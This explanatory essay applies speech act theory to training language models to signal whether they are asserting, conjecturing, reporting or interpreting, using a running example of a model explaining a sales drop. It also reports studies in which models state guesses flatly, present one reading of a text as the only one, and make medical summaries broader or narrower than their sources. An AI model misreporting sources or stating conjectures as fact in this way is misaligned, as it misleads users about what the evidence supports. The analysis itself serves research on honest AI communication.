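# Training language models to signal whether they are asserting, conjecturing or interpreting

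## What a speech act is, and whether a model can perform one

A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, guessing, promising or asking. Philosophers and linguists have studied speech acts since the middle of the twentieth century, nearly always with human speakers in mind. The subject now matters in practice for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can write a guess in exactly the same form as a sentence it has good grounds for. Anyone who wants to train a model to signal the difference needs to know what kind of difference it is.

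Suppose a user uploads a company report and asks a model why sales fell. The model writes:

> Sales fell 12% in the third quarter. The July price rise caused the drop. The chair is warning of a dividend cut with the phrase "a year of transition".

The model can assert the 12% fall in sales because the figure is in the company report, where the user can check it. The report gives no cause for the fall. The model inferred one from a price rise in July and the drop in sales soon after, which is enough evidence for a conjecture but not for an assertion. Asserting a claim means presenting it as true and answering for it, whereas conjecturing means putting it forward on some evidence without presenting it as known. The dividend sentence is an interpretation. The chair did write "a year of transition", but competent readers could take the phrase differently, perhaps as a reference to a new chief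 executive or as the kind of filler found in most chairs' letters.

All three sentences are bare declaratives, which are statements without a mark. A mark is any word, phrase, label or layout that tells the reader which act the writer is performing. Acting on each sentence, though, carries a different risk. If a user repeats the 12% figure to her board, the worst case is a copying error that she could have caught in a minute. If she reverses the price rise and a lost contract caused the fall, she gives up revenue for nothing. If she sells her shares over the dividend, she is relying on one reading of four words, and she can't confirm that reading until the board announces the payment.

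*How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962), a set of lectures given at Harvard in 1955, distinguishes three acts involved in speaking. The locutionary act is uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* uttering them, such as stating, warning or protesting. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* uttering them, such as persuading or alarming someone. A man who says "You can't do that" may protest in saying it and stop the other person by saying it. A rough test for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts is whether the speaker can perform the act by naming it. A speaker can warn someone with the words "I warn you that", but can't convince anyone with the words "I convince you that".

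With the price-rise sentence, the locution is the claim about July, and the effect might be that the user cancels the increase. It is unclear whether the act in between is an assertion or a guess, and a mark has to show her which it is.

### Force and content

Austin distinguished a sentence's force, the kind of speech act it performs, from its meaning. Someone who hears "It is going to charge" may understand every word and know which animal the speaker means, but still not know whether this is a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

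In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle writes a speech act as F(p), where F is its force and p is its content. Let p be the claim that the July price rise caused the fall in sales. An analyst who asserts p and an analyst who conjectures p differ in F, but the same facts would make p true in both cases. A fact-checker who grades each claim in a model's answer as true or false therefore checks only p. If the price rise did cause the fall, the claim passes even if the model was guessing.

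The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments that force is not just content the speaker has left out. If it were, the model's sentence would be short for "I conjecture that the July price rise caused it". First, a speaker who predicted "You'll be more punctual" and then added "I don't mean that as a prediction" would be contradicting herself, when she is only being odd. Second, "I predict you'll be more punctual" must itself be said with some force, so it would need its own unspoken prefix, and so on without end. Austin makes a related point that anyone who replies "That is just a fact about you" to "I think that p" has misunderstood it. Likewise, a model that writes "My guess is that the price rise caused it" is still talking about sales.

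In speech, tone of voice conveys much of an utterance's force. Writers rely on cruder means, such as punctuation, adverbs like "probably", and connecting words like "therefore", which can stand in for "I conclude that". Circumstances also help to show force. If someone who can't see into the next room says "There are fifty people in the next room", Austin would take the speaker to be guessing or conjecturing, even if the sentence contains no hedge, because the speaker is in no position to state it.

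*The Polite Liar* (2025) reaches the opposite verdict on a similar case. A model with no access to a calendar writes "The meeting is at 3 PM", and the paper classes this as an assertion because it claims knowledge and leads the user to rely on it. Both verdicts seem right, and they probably differ because the hearers know different things. Austin's hearer knows about the wall, but a chatbot's user often doesn't know whether the model opened the calendar, and the user with the company report can't tell which of the three sentences came from a page. When two people talk in a corridor, the context can make it obvious that a flat sentence is a guess. A chatbot's user mostly lacks that context, so the wording has to make the sentence's force clear.

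Speech act theory covered conjecturing and interpreting from the start. Austin sorted verbs for speech acts into five classes. His "expositives", which show how a remark fits into an argument or conversation, include "state", "report", "conjecture" and "interpret". His "verdictives", which give a finding on something hard to be certain about, include "interpret as" and "read it as". Austin offered these lists tentatively. Searle objected that they classify English verbs rather than acts, and that two verbs may name the same act. The presence of "interpret" in both classes lends some support to his objection.

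Searle sorted speech acts by their purpose. His assertives (the *Taxonomy* calls them "representatives") commit the speaker, in varying degrees, to the truth of something. He writes that stating flatly and putting forward a hypothesis are "in the same line of business", unlike requesting. This similarity complicates the usual definitions of assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry points out that philosophers often describe asserting as presenting a proposition as true, but a person who guesses also does that in some weaker sense. Searle later worked out finer conditions for speech acts with Daniel Vanderveken.

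### Whether a model asserts anything

Austin and Searle assumed that speakers mean something by their words and that others can hold them to it. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model is such a speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for an asserter. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that their function is to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained to predict the next piece of text fails the first requirement, because its outputs function at most to be probable. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a usable assistant, may give the outputs a descriptive function if it aims at "groundedness" or "correctness". Butlin and Viebahn conclude that even then the model does not assert, because nobody can sanction it.

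The argument depends mostly on the notion of sanction, for which Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out three conditions: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and that training on human ratings might make a model sensitive to their judgements. But they don't accept that losing credibility could be bad for it. They give the example of a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a complaints button enough times. Users track its accuracy and it responds, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature, because it has no interests to damage. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

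Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots can assert gives them too little credit. Informing people is arguably part of what a chatbot's output is for. The same chatbot can switch to asking, recommending or storytelling, which looks like a change of force, and when challenged, it will often defend or withdraw a claim. They compare it to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!". The child only partly grasps the words and has little sense of reputation, but is on the way to asserting, which they call "proto-assertion". Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, hold instead that promising and asserting do not come in degrees.

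An older objection goes by way of the mind. Assertion is intentional speech, so a system without beliefs or intentions cannot do it, just as ants that happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would have asserted nothing. On this view a model gets as far as "quasi-assertion". (Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches a stronger denial from the premise that models cannot learn causal relations, an empirical premise that better models could overturn.)

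Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives the reply that a defender of models should make, which is to grant all of this and ask what difference it makes to the hearer. The hearer may gain knowledge whenever a reliable process connects the sentence to the information behind it, even if nothing in that process counts as a belief. In Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's example, passengers seem to learn from an airport loudspeaker announcement in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it.

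Almotahari thinks this reply defeats the objection from intentions, but still denies that models assert. Almotahari argues that in the best human cases, people pass on knowledge by cooperating. The speaker cares about getting things right for the hearer, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect, and in a joint project such respect calls for respect in return. Someone who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence therefore owes an apology, but nobody owes a chatbot an apology for closing the tab. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had such respect and is doing something other than asserting. This conclusion depends largely on reserving "assertion" for one especially direct way of passing on knowledge, as Almotahari openly says. The argument is compatible with a reliable model passing on knowledge much as animal signals do. Mallory (2023), who treats conversation with a chatbot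 as a kind of make-believe, likewise thinks that people can learn from one much as they learn from measuring devices.

A thermometer's owner can learn once how far to trust it because its reliability barely changes over a day, but a chatbot's reliability can change from one sentence to the next, as it did in the answer about sales. A reader who regards the model purely as an instrument therefore wants something like an error bar on each sentence, which is close to what a reader who regards it as a speaker wants from a mark.

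The dispute matters more for deciding who is responsible for a mistake. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that accountability cannot pass to machines. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy does not close the responsibility gap, and that we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden the notion of responsibility. Often a person soon becomes responsible for the claim. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their own behalf. A user who pastes "The July price rise caused it" into a memo, for example, has asserted it herself.

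Almost all of this is argument without experiment. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) note this and test a narrower question, whether models take the speech act into account when they judge what somebody else says. They use a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. If she is only reading the first half off a worksheet, she isn't committed to it, so it is no longer odd for her to add that she doesn't believe it.

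The team built such sentences from 200 propositions and asked twelve models whether what the speaker said made sense. When the speaker read the first half aloud instead of asserting it, the share of yes answers rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. The same change added only 6 and 15 points for an ordinary coherent sentence, so most of these models do separate the act from the words. But their reasoning traces suggest that they remembered Moore's paradox and applied a rule about it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their traces. Zheng and colleagues found that what each model would say in a given state of belief did not match how it interpreted other speakers, so a model that can judge somebody else's sentence correctly may still fail to apply the distinction to its own.

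A developer doesn't have to settle whether a model can make assertions, because readers treat its sentences as assertions anyway. Williams and Bayne point to the common complaint that models "hallucinate". The complaint makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts, and people worry much less about falsehoods in a short story they asked for. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that in ordinary life people have to listen to each other's utterances as assertions. There is little reason to expect readers to stop doing this when the writer is a model.

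Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, asks what entitles a chatbot to give a flat yes or no when a citizen wants to know whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt. Jülich argues that the chatbot needs grounds that an auditor can check and the citizen can identify and challenge, and that without them it should return "Undetermined". Jülich intends this standard for high-stakes public questions, and it would be burdensome for a query about sales, but any assertion raises the question of what entitles the model to make it. The user will take "The July price rise caused it" as an assertion and assume it has the backing that assertions usually have, when the only evidence is that the dates coincide. The model can look for better grounds or word the sentence as a guess.

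## The conditions for asserting and for conjecturing

Suppose a trainer is reviewing the model's answer about falling sales and must decide which sentences can stay as flat assertions. She needs conditions that she can check and a colleague would apply in the same way. Searle and Vanderveken (1985) offer a first set in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*. They divide the force of a speech act into seven components and hold that two acts have the same force only if all seven match.

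An act's *point* is the purpose built into it. Asserting and conjecturing have the same point, which is to say how things are. They differ in the *strength* with which the speaker pursues it, since someone who conjectures commits herself less firmly to the truth of the claim. Two other components hardly matter for the sales answer. The *mode of achievement* is any special way in which the speaker must perform the act. To testify, for example, a person must speak as a witness. *Propositional content conditions* limit what the act can be about. A prediction, for example, can't be about the past.

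*Preparatory conditions* are the circumstances that a speaker takes for granted in performing the act. All assertives share the condition that the speaker has reasons, grounds or evidence for the claim. Stronger acts, such as swearing to a claim, need better grounds than weaker ones, such as offering it as a hypothesis. *Sincerity conditions* concern the state of mind that the act expresses, which for assertives is belief. The last component is the strength of that state of mind.

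The preparatory conditions are probably the most useful of these to a trainer, because they need not be facts about the speaker's mind. She can check whether the model had grounds for the 12% figure by opening the company report. She will find it much harder to settle whether the model believes the figure. Her nearest substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer.

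Searle and Vanderveken also distinguish an act that fails from one that succeeds but is defective. Someone who makes a statement on hopelessly insufficient evidence has still made a statement. Thin evidence therefore doesn't turn "The July price rise caused the drop" into a conjecture. The sentence is a defective assertion. The trainer has two labels to assign, one for the act that the wording performs and one for the act that the evidence supports, and the sentence needs rewriting when the labels differ. (Strictly, Searle and Vanderveken make force depend on the speaker's intentions. Since philosophers dispute whether a model has any, the trainer has to go by the wording.)

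### From asserting to guessing

Searle and Vanderveken go on to define more than thirty English verbs for assertives. They take assertion as the baseline and give it a strength of 0. Five of the verbs bear on the sales answer:

- **Assert**: present the claim as true at strength 0, with no special conditions.
- **Suggest**: do the same at strength −1.
- **Conjecture**: assert weakly, as in suggesting, while presupposing at least slight evidence for the claim.
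- **Hypothesize**: put the claim forward weakly on some evidence or another sort of reason.
- **Guess**: put the claim forward weakly, possibly as "an unfounded stab in the dark".

If Σ stands for an act's preparatory conditions, the entry for conjecturing comes to this:

Σ(conjecture that P) = Σ(suggest that P) ∪ {the speaker now has evidence for P}

The strengths are only ranks. Insisting and swearing both have a strength of +1, and the system does not convert steps on the scale into probabilities.

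By these definitions the price-rise sentence should have been a conjecture, because the timing is some evidence for it. If the user had asked which competitor picked up the lost customers, and the company report named no competitors, any name the model gave would be a guess. People say "my guess is" in both situations, but a trainer can separate them by asking whether anything in the model's context is evidence for the claim.

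Searle and Vanderveken say that every assertive presupposes grounds, but their entry for guessing classes it as an assertive and allows a guess to have none. Either guessing isn't an assertive or some assertives don't require grounds.

### Whether a conjecture is a weak assertion

In *Speech acts, attitudes, and scientific practice*, McKaughan (2012) makes a similar point about belief. Scientists routinely propose and investigate a hypothesis without believing it or committing themselves to its truth. If assertives require belief and commitment, then hypothesizing, conjecturing, speculating and guessing can't be assertives. Searle had tried to include them by allowing that the degree of belief and commitment "may approach or even reach zero". McKaughan replies that this makes the conditions empty, which seems right, since a speaker could then meet the belief condition without believing what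 they say.

The problem comes up outside science too. An analyst might propose that a website outage caused the fall in sales, even though she thinks it unlikely, because checking the server logs would settle the question in ten minutes. She is saying that the idea is worth checking, not weakly asserting that there was an outage.

The objection applies less clearly to conjecture. Simion (2022), in *The epistemic normativity of conjecture*, separates conjecturing from what she calls tabling a hypothesis. She draws on a 1979 classification by Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, in which a person who hypothesizes expresses the belief that a claim's consequences are worth considering. A person who conjectures expresses the belief that there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe the claim. If a lecturer says "I conjecture that I will teach epistemology next year" and turns out to have had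 no reason to think so, her listeners can fairly ask why she said it. The same complaint would not apply to the outage example. Simion admits that many writers, including the philosopher Karl Popper, use the two words interchangeably. If the words do mean the same thing, she offers her distinction as a proposal for improving how we use them.

Simion's account still differs from Searle and Vanderveken's, in which a speaker who conjectures expresses a weak belief in the claim. For Simion, the speaker conveys the state of their evidence and need not hold any belief about the claim, because they are still inquiring and may be suspending judgement. Someone who conjectures that the price rise caused the drop is in effect asserting that they have some reason to think so, but not enough. Simion holds that asserting requires knowledge, so she concludes that a conjecture is permissible only if the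 speaker knows that they have some warrant, but not sufficient warrant, to believe the claim.

An earlier version of the rule required the speaker to know that *there is* no sufficient warrant. Simion dropped this requirement because a scientist's conjecture shouldn't become improper when, unknown to her, a colleague on the other side of the world finds decisive evidence. The revision suits language models well because a model that has seen only a company's published report can still properly conjecture about why sales fell, even if an internal memo settles the question.

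Simion argues that conjecture is in one respect more demanding than assertion, though most philosophers who mention it treat it as undemanding. A speaker needs less evidence to conjecture something than to assert it, but she also has to know how good her evidence is. A model that puts "I suspect" in front of every sentence doesn't meet this condition, even when its evidence happens to be weak.

Simion's rule has an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit rules out conjecturing what one knows, because that misleads the listener about how much one knows. For example, a doctor who conjectures that a patient has the flu and then adds that her evidence is conclusive sounds odd, because she should simply have said that he has it. The lower limit is more contentious. Suppose a detective's evidence makes it 40% likely that the butler committed the murder and 10% likely for each of the victim's six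 sons. Many people would say that she can conjecture that the butler did it. Simion says that she may do so only for practical reasons, because she has to pursue somebody. Simion's rule requires evidence that favours the claim more than slightly over its denial, and the detective's evidence makes it 60% likely that the butler is innocent.

If Searle and Vanderveken are right, a trainer could score the model's confidence in each claim, then set a threshold for asserting and a lower one for conjecturing. This could work for claims that the model offers as answers, but ideas that it offers for testing need their own category. For example, a model might give 10% to the outage and 10% to a bad guess about a competitor's name. The user should spend ten minutes checking the logs for the outage, but can probably ignore the name. Simion's account also requires checking whether the model can say what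 its evidence is, which a confidence score doesn't show.

### How strong the grounds for an assertion must be

None of this specifies how much evidence an assertion needs. The best-known answer is the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson stated as the rule that one should assert a claim only if one knows it. Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* sets out the evidence for this norm.

Part of the evidence is a variant of Moore's puzzle, "It is raining but I do not know it is", which is as odd to assert as the version about belief. According to Benton, a speaker who asserts the first half presents themselves as knowing it, and then denies knowing it in the second half.

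More evidence comes from how people respond to assertions. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair reply, even when the speaker never mentioned knowledge. "Do you know that?" is sharper, and "You don't know that!" rejects the speaker's authority outright. If she can't defend herself, the conversation will probably go on as though nobody had established the claim. People also treat "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" as the same request, and they decline both with "I don't know". Hedges fit the pattern as well. "Perhaps Amia went home early" goes easily with an admission that one doesn't know, but it is odd to add "indeed, I know this". (Van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, builds a theory of hedges on this idea, with knowledge as the default signal of a declarative sentence.)

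Some defenders of the norm also appeal to lotteries. Many people feel that a ticket-holder shouldn't flatly say "My ticket will lose" before the draw, however long the odds. If they are right, very high confidence isn't enough for an assertion, and a trainer can't use a probability threshold alone to decide when a model may assert something. Not everyone shares this intuition, though, and Benton doesn't rely on it.

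Among the weaker rivals, Jennifer Lackey's norm requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe on the speaker's evidence, and Matthew Weiner's requires that it be true. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, argues for a stronger norm that requires certainty, by a standard that shifts with context. Experimenters have tested whether ordinary people think an assertion has to be true. According to *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a critic's studies seemed to show that people approve of false assertions, but follow-up studies that removed a confound again found that people expect assertions to be true.

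The rival norms differ on honest mistakes. Suppose the company report has a misprint and sales actually fell 21%. Under the knowledge norm, a model that repeats "12%" has broken the rule, though it has a good excuse, while under Lackey's norm it has done nothing wrong. Penalising the sentence would punish the model for a misprint it couldn't detect, so it seems better to reward the model for having good grounds here and correct the figure separately.

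### The case that assertion is weak

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, think the standard for asserting is far lower than any of this. They argue that people may assert things they don't know or aren't sure of, and sometimes things they think are less than 50% likely.

In one everyday example, Liam knows his friend John's tastes and thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When somebody asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. When asked who will win, a colleague says, "It'll be Claire", though her chance is only one in four. In a third, a host who has 98 acceptances for a gala says that 98 guests are coming. If each guest independently has a 1% chance of dropping out, the probability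 that all 98 turn up is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37%.

The way people ask for and pass on information also seems to fit. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get a flat answer such as "Joe will win". Somebody who hears Liam's remark about dinner can report that Liam *thinks* John will bring Indian food, but would go too far in reporting that Liam is *certain* of it.

Mandelkern and Dorst then question the evidence for the knowledge norm. The challenge "How do you know?" isn't always in order. It would be absurd if Liam had just said "I don't know" and answered only because somebody pressed him. Their argument about Moore's puzzle is more ingenious. A contestant on a game show doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started and has to guess. She can say "The war started in 1760." She can also say, if asked, that she doesn't know whether it did. However, she can't join the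 two with "but". Since each half is acceptable on its own, a ban on asserting what one doesn't know can't explain why the combination is bad.

The same oddity arises when a speaker denies meeting a standard much higher than knowledge. "The butternut squash are in aisle 4, but I'm not absolutely certain" sounds odd, though nobody thinks a shop assistant needs absolute certainty to direct a customer to the squash. Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively suggest that a speaker has to *act* as if she were certain while making the assertion, whatever her evidence. They call this epistemic posturing and say they don't know why such a rule would exist.

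In their positive account, a speaker should give the strongest answer she believes to the question at hand, and belief is weak as well. A good answer balances accuracy against informativeness. "John will bring Indian" might be wrong, but it helps the person choosing the wine, whereas "John will bring something" is safe and nearly useless. The right balance depends on the setting, and they accept that a witness under oath shouldn't say whatever she happens to think.

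Some defenders of the knowledge norm reply that these examples are predictions and guesses, which have weaker rules of their own. Mandelkern and Dorst, who trace this reply to Benton and van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion*, ask how anyone could tell such acts from assertions without already assuming that assertions need strong grounds. They reject a related reply, that "Joe will win" is short for "I think Joe will win", because "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds fine and "Joe will win, but I don't know" doesn't.

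Other replies are more convincing. In the game show, everybody already knows that the contestant is guessing, so her flat sentence misleads nobody. Even then, many people would find "My guess is 1760" more natural. When we ask what someone thinks, we may be setting only a minimum, which she can exceed by telling us what she knows. Saying that Liam thinks something doesn't imply that he *merely* thinks it. The most serious reply, about posturing, is that a rule telling speakers only to act certain would do nothing to keep their assertions reliable, so listeners would have little reason to rely on them. Some further rule would have to keep assertions reliable, and the obvious candidate is one that requires speakers to know what they assert.

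Philosophers haven't settled this, and a trainer can probably leave it to them. Mandelkern and Dorst's best cases work because the people talking share a sense of how little anyone knows. They explain why so many of their examples concern future events by saying that standards drop when everyone understands that certainty isn't available. The user with the company report has no such understanding. If Mandelkern and Dorst are also right about posturing, her position is worse, because every unhedged sentence comes with a show of certainty from which she can learn nothing about the evidence.

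### Where the line falls in the sales answer

Nearly every view would allow the model to assert that sales fell 12%. The model has read the figure in the company's own document, and if the document is right, the model's statement is as well grounded as a person's would be. Vollet's shifting standard might require a second source before the figure goes into a legal filing.

The theories disagree about whether a model may say that the price rise caused the drop in sales. Suppose the evidence resembles the detective's, with the price rise 40% likely to be the main cause and six other causes at 10% each. For Mandelkern and Dorst, the model could still answer "Why did sales fall?" with a flat "The July price rise caused the drop", since that is its best guess and tells the user a lot. Under the knowledge norm, the model may not assert this. Searle and Vanderveken would let the model conjecture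 it on slight evidence. Simion wouldn't allow even a conjecture, because something else probably caused the drop.

A careful speaker can avoid the problem by changing the claim. "The price rise is the most likely single cause, but the odds are against it" is an assertion about the state of the evidence, and the model could have good grounds for it. If the price rise were 70% likely to be the cause, "I suspect the price rise caused it" would meet both Simion's condition and Searle and Vanderveken's. The model could flatly assert that the price rise caused the fall in sales if the company had raised prices in only half its shops, sales had fallen only there, and nothing else had distinguished those shops.

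The dividend sentence raises a question about what a text means as well as about evidence. But nobody could *know* from four ambiguous words that a dividend cut is coming, so the knowledge norm rules out the unhedged version. Mandelkern and Dorst could allow that version as an answer to "What do you think the chair is hinting at?"

For a chatbot's ordinary answers, the knowledge norm looks like the better default, mainly because the user can't see when the model is guessing. A trainer can apply it by imagining that the user asks "How do you know?" about each claim. For the 12%, the model can point to the figure in the company report. For the price rise, it can only say that sales fell soon afterwards, which is a reason to suspect the price rise but doesn't rule out the lost contract.

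Imagining the challenge also helps show what each act makes the speaker responsible for. John Turri, whose work Simion discusses, ranks speech acts by how much credibility the speaker stakes. A speaker stakes more by swearing than by asserting, and more by asserting than by conjecturing. Van Elswyk similarly argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge reduces the responsibility a speaker takes on. Some responsibility remains, so someone who conjectures can still fairly be asked "Why would you say that?"

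Suppose the user then finds proof that the lost contract caused the whole drop. If the model had asserted that the price rise caused it, it said something false and needs to take it back. If the model had conjectured this, the claim is still false, but on Simion's account the model was right that it had some evidence and not enough. It should drop the conjecture and say what overturned it. Mandelkern and Dorst point out that doubt alone doesn't require a retraction. A woman who says that her car is around the corner can stand by her remark while admitting that she isn't absolutely certain, but not after admitting that she doesn't believe it.

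With the knowledge norm for assertion and Simion's two limits for conjecture, the conditions are as follows:

| | Assertion | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds required** | Enough to know the claim, such as a source or check that settles it and leaves no serious rival open | Evidence that the speaker can name and that makes the claim more likely than not, without settling it |
| **What the speaker answers for** | The truth of the claim, and a good answer to "How do you know?" | Having the evidence and judging its strength correctly, and a good answer to "Why would you say that?" |
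| **What counts as misuse** | Stating flatly what the evidence only suggests | Conjecturing with no evidence, or conjecturing what the evidence already settles |
| **How to withdraw** | Take the claim back explicitly and say whether it is false or only unproven; if the remaining evidence still favours it, conjecture it instead | Drop the claim and say what weakened it; if new evidence proves it, assert it instead |

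## Reporting a text and interpreting it

In the sales answer, the model copied the 12% figure from the company report, but it based the dividend warning on its reading of the chair's phrase "a year of transition" in the same report. Content from a source therefore needs two labels of its own, alongside assertion and conjecture. To *report* is to say what the source says, as confidently as the source says it. To *interpret* is to say what a text, a remark or a body of data means when competent readers could reasonably disagree.

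A trainer can tell a report from an interpretation by asking whether competent readers of the text would agree that the claim is what the text says. They would agree that the chair expects "a year of transition", so that claim is a report, but the claim that the chair is warning of a dividend cut is an interpretation because they would not all agree on it. A report doesn't have to be a quotation. If the company had printed only its sales for the two quarters, £50 million and £44 million, "According to the company, sales fell 12%" would still be a report, because everyone who does the calculation gets the same answer.

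Which readers count as competent depends on the text. An auditor's "qualified opinion" sounds like praise to many people, but accountants know that it means the auditor has reservations, so a model that explains this is reporting. For everyday words, lay people may be the competent readers. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) notes that American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a contract. A lawyer's reading isn't much help with that.

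The test can't require unanimity either. Purushothama and colleagues use a set of 138 insurance disputes, with verdicts from about 30 lay people on each. In one, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Paint isn't water, yet 17% of the answers were that her policy covered the damage. A trainer has to choose a cut-off below full agreement, and should probably let annotators talk to each other first, in case one of them has missed a line.

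Dropping the words "according to the company" turns a report into an assertion. If the 12% turns out to be a misprint, "The company reports a 12% fall" is still correct and "Sales fell 12%" is false. In the same format as the conditions for asserting and conjecturing, the conditions for these two acts are:

| | Report | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds required** | A passage that the reader can check | Features of the text or its setting that favour this reading over its rivals |
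| **What the speaker answers for** | Matching the source, including its scope and its hedges, but not the truth of what it says | Having those grounds, and telling the reader that other readings exist |
| **What counts as misuse** | Making the source sound surer, broader or more cautious than it is | Giving one reading as the only one, or inventing a rival to a plain text |
| **How to withdraw** | Correct the wording against the source | Say which rival now looks better, and why |

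### Why a confident reading still needs a mark

A reader can be confident in an interpretation, so "probably" is a poor way to mark one. A teacher who has taught *The Great Gatsby* for thirty years may have no doubt about what the green light on Daisy's dock stands for, but she should still tell her pupils that other good readers interpret it differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions a tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy, an education charity, that didn't do this. Speaking as Gatsby, the chatbot explained the light as a yearning for the past and for Daisy, which is a good interpretation, but it gave pupils no indication that it was interpreting.

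Conversely, a model working from a bad scan may be unsure whether the figure is 12% or 72%, although anyone with a clean copy could tell at a glance. It needs to say that it can't make out the number, and there is no rival interpretation to mention.

Intrinsic confidence is a poor detector of interpretation, because a model can give the same reading every time even when the text allows others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar point about the broad principles that AI companies use to train models, such as choosing what is best for humanity. When models give different answers about how such a principle applies, people at least find out that it is open to interpretation. If every model gave the same answer, applying the principle would still involve a choice, but nobody would notice it.

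Philosophers of art have argued about whether interpretations can be true. Joseph Margolis held that they are plausible rather than true, which allows two interpretations to stand even though they would contradict each other if both were asserted as true. Monroe Beardsley held that incompatible interpretations can't both be true, so critics who offer them have a real disagreement. One worry about Margolis's view is that "plausible" normally means "plausibly true". If no interpretation can be true, it's hard to say what makes one more plausible than another.

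His view seems to suit some texts better than others. American judges have had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and there may be no hidden fact that would answer this. But the chair either meant to prepare shareholders for a dividend cut or didn't, and somebody could ask the chair. A model can avoid taking sides by saying that the phrase can bear one reading, giving the reasons, and adding that it can also bear another. Both philosophers could accept that claim.

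### Reports that lose the source's strength

Suppose the company report had said that the price rise "may have contributed" to the fall in sales, and the model told the user that the company blames the price rise. The topic and the cause are right, but the user now thinks management has reached a conclusion.

The largest test of this slippage discussed here is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full clinical articles from leading journals. They checked whether each summary's conclusions were broader than the original's in any of three ways. A summary could omit the quantities or the sample, so that a result about certain patients became a claim about a whole class. It could also change a finding from the past tense to the present,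 or turn a finding into a recommendation.

One abstract described an operation on the deep veins of people with severely blocked leg arteries and no conventional surgical option. It said the operation "was safe and could be performed successfully". The summary by DeepSeek, a language model, called the operation "a safe and effective treatment option". Surgeons can perform an operation successfully without helping the patient much, so "effective" is a new claim.

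Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. With a plain request for a summary, the number rose to 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the originals, and neither did the digests that human experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. For the full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' digests.

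Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's broad summaries rose from 46 in 100 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether this resembles the way people told not to think of a pink elephant then think of one, but they didn't test the idea. Another possible explanation is length. They counted a summary as broad if it contained even one broad claim, so a prompt that produces longer summaries would raise the count by itself. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

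Most of these errors change the content of a claim, not its force in Searle's sense. "Was associated" and "is associated" are both assertions, but the second is broader. Turning a finding into advice does change the force, but this was rare, occurring in no more than 10 of 200 summaries for any of the older models. Both kinds of error mislead readers into thinking that the original writers committed themselves to more than they did.

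Adding hedges doesn't make an overbroad summary accurate. Many of the overbroad summaries already contained words like "suggests" and "may". A summary can say that a drug "may be effective in young people with diabetes" when the trial tested two doses over 26 weeks in patients on particular treatments. A model rewarded simply for hedging its summaries could learn to write sentences like that one. It could also learn to make firm findings sound doubtful, which is misreporting too. Claude 2 narrowed the original's conclusion in 13 of 200 summaries and broadened it in 10.

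The newest models in this study date from early 2025, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. However, most of the newer models tested overgeneralised more than the older ones, so the trend isn't reassuring.

### Whether models notice how people put things

A model can't convey how strongly a speaker is committed to a claim without detecting that commitment. Several experiments from 2026 test how models respond when the same claim is phrased differently.

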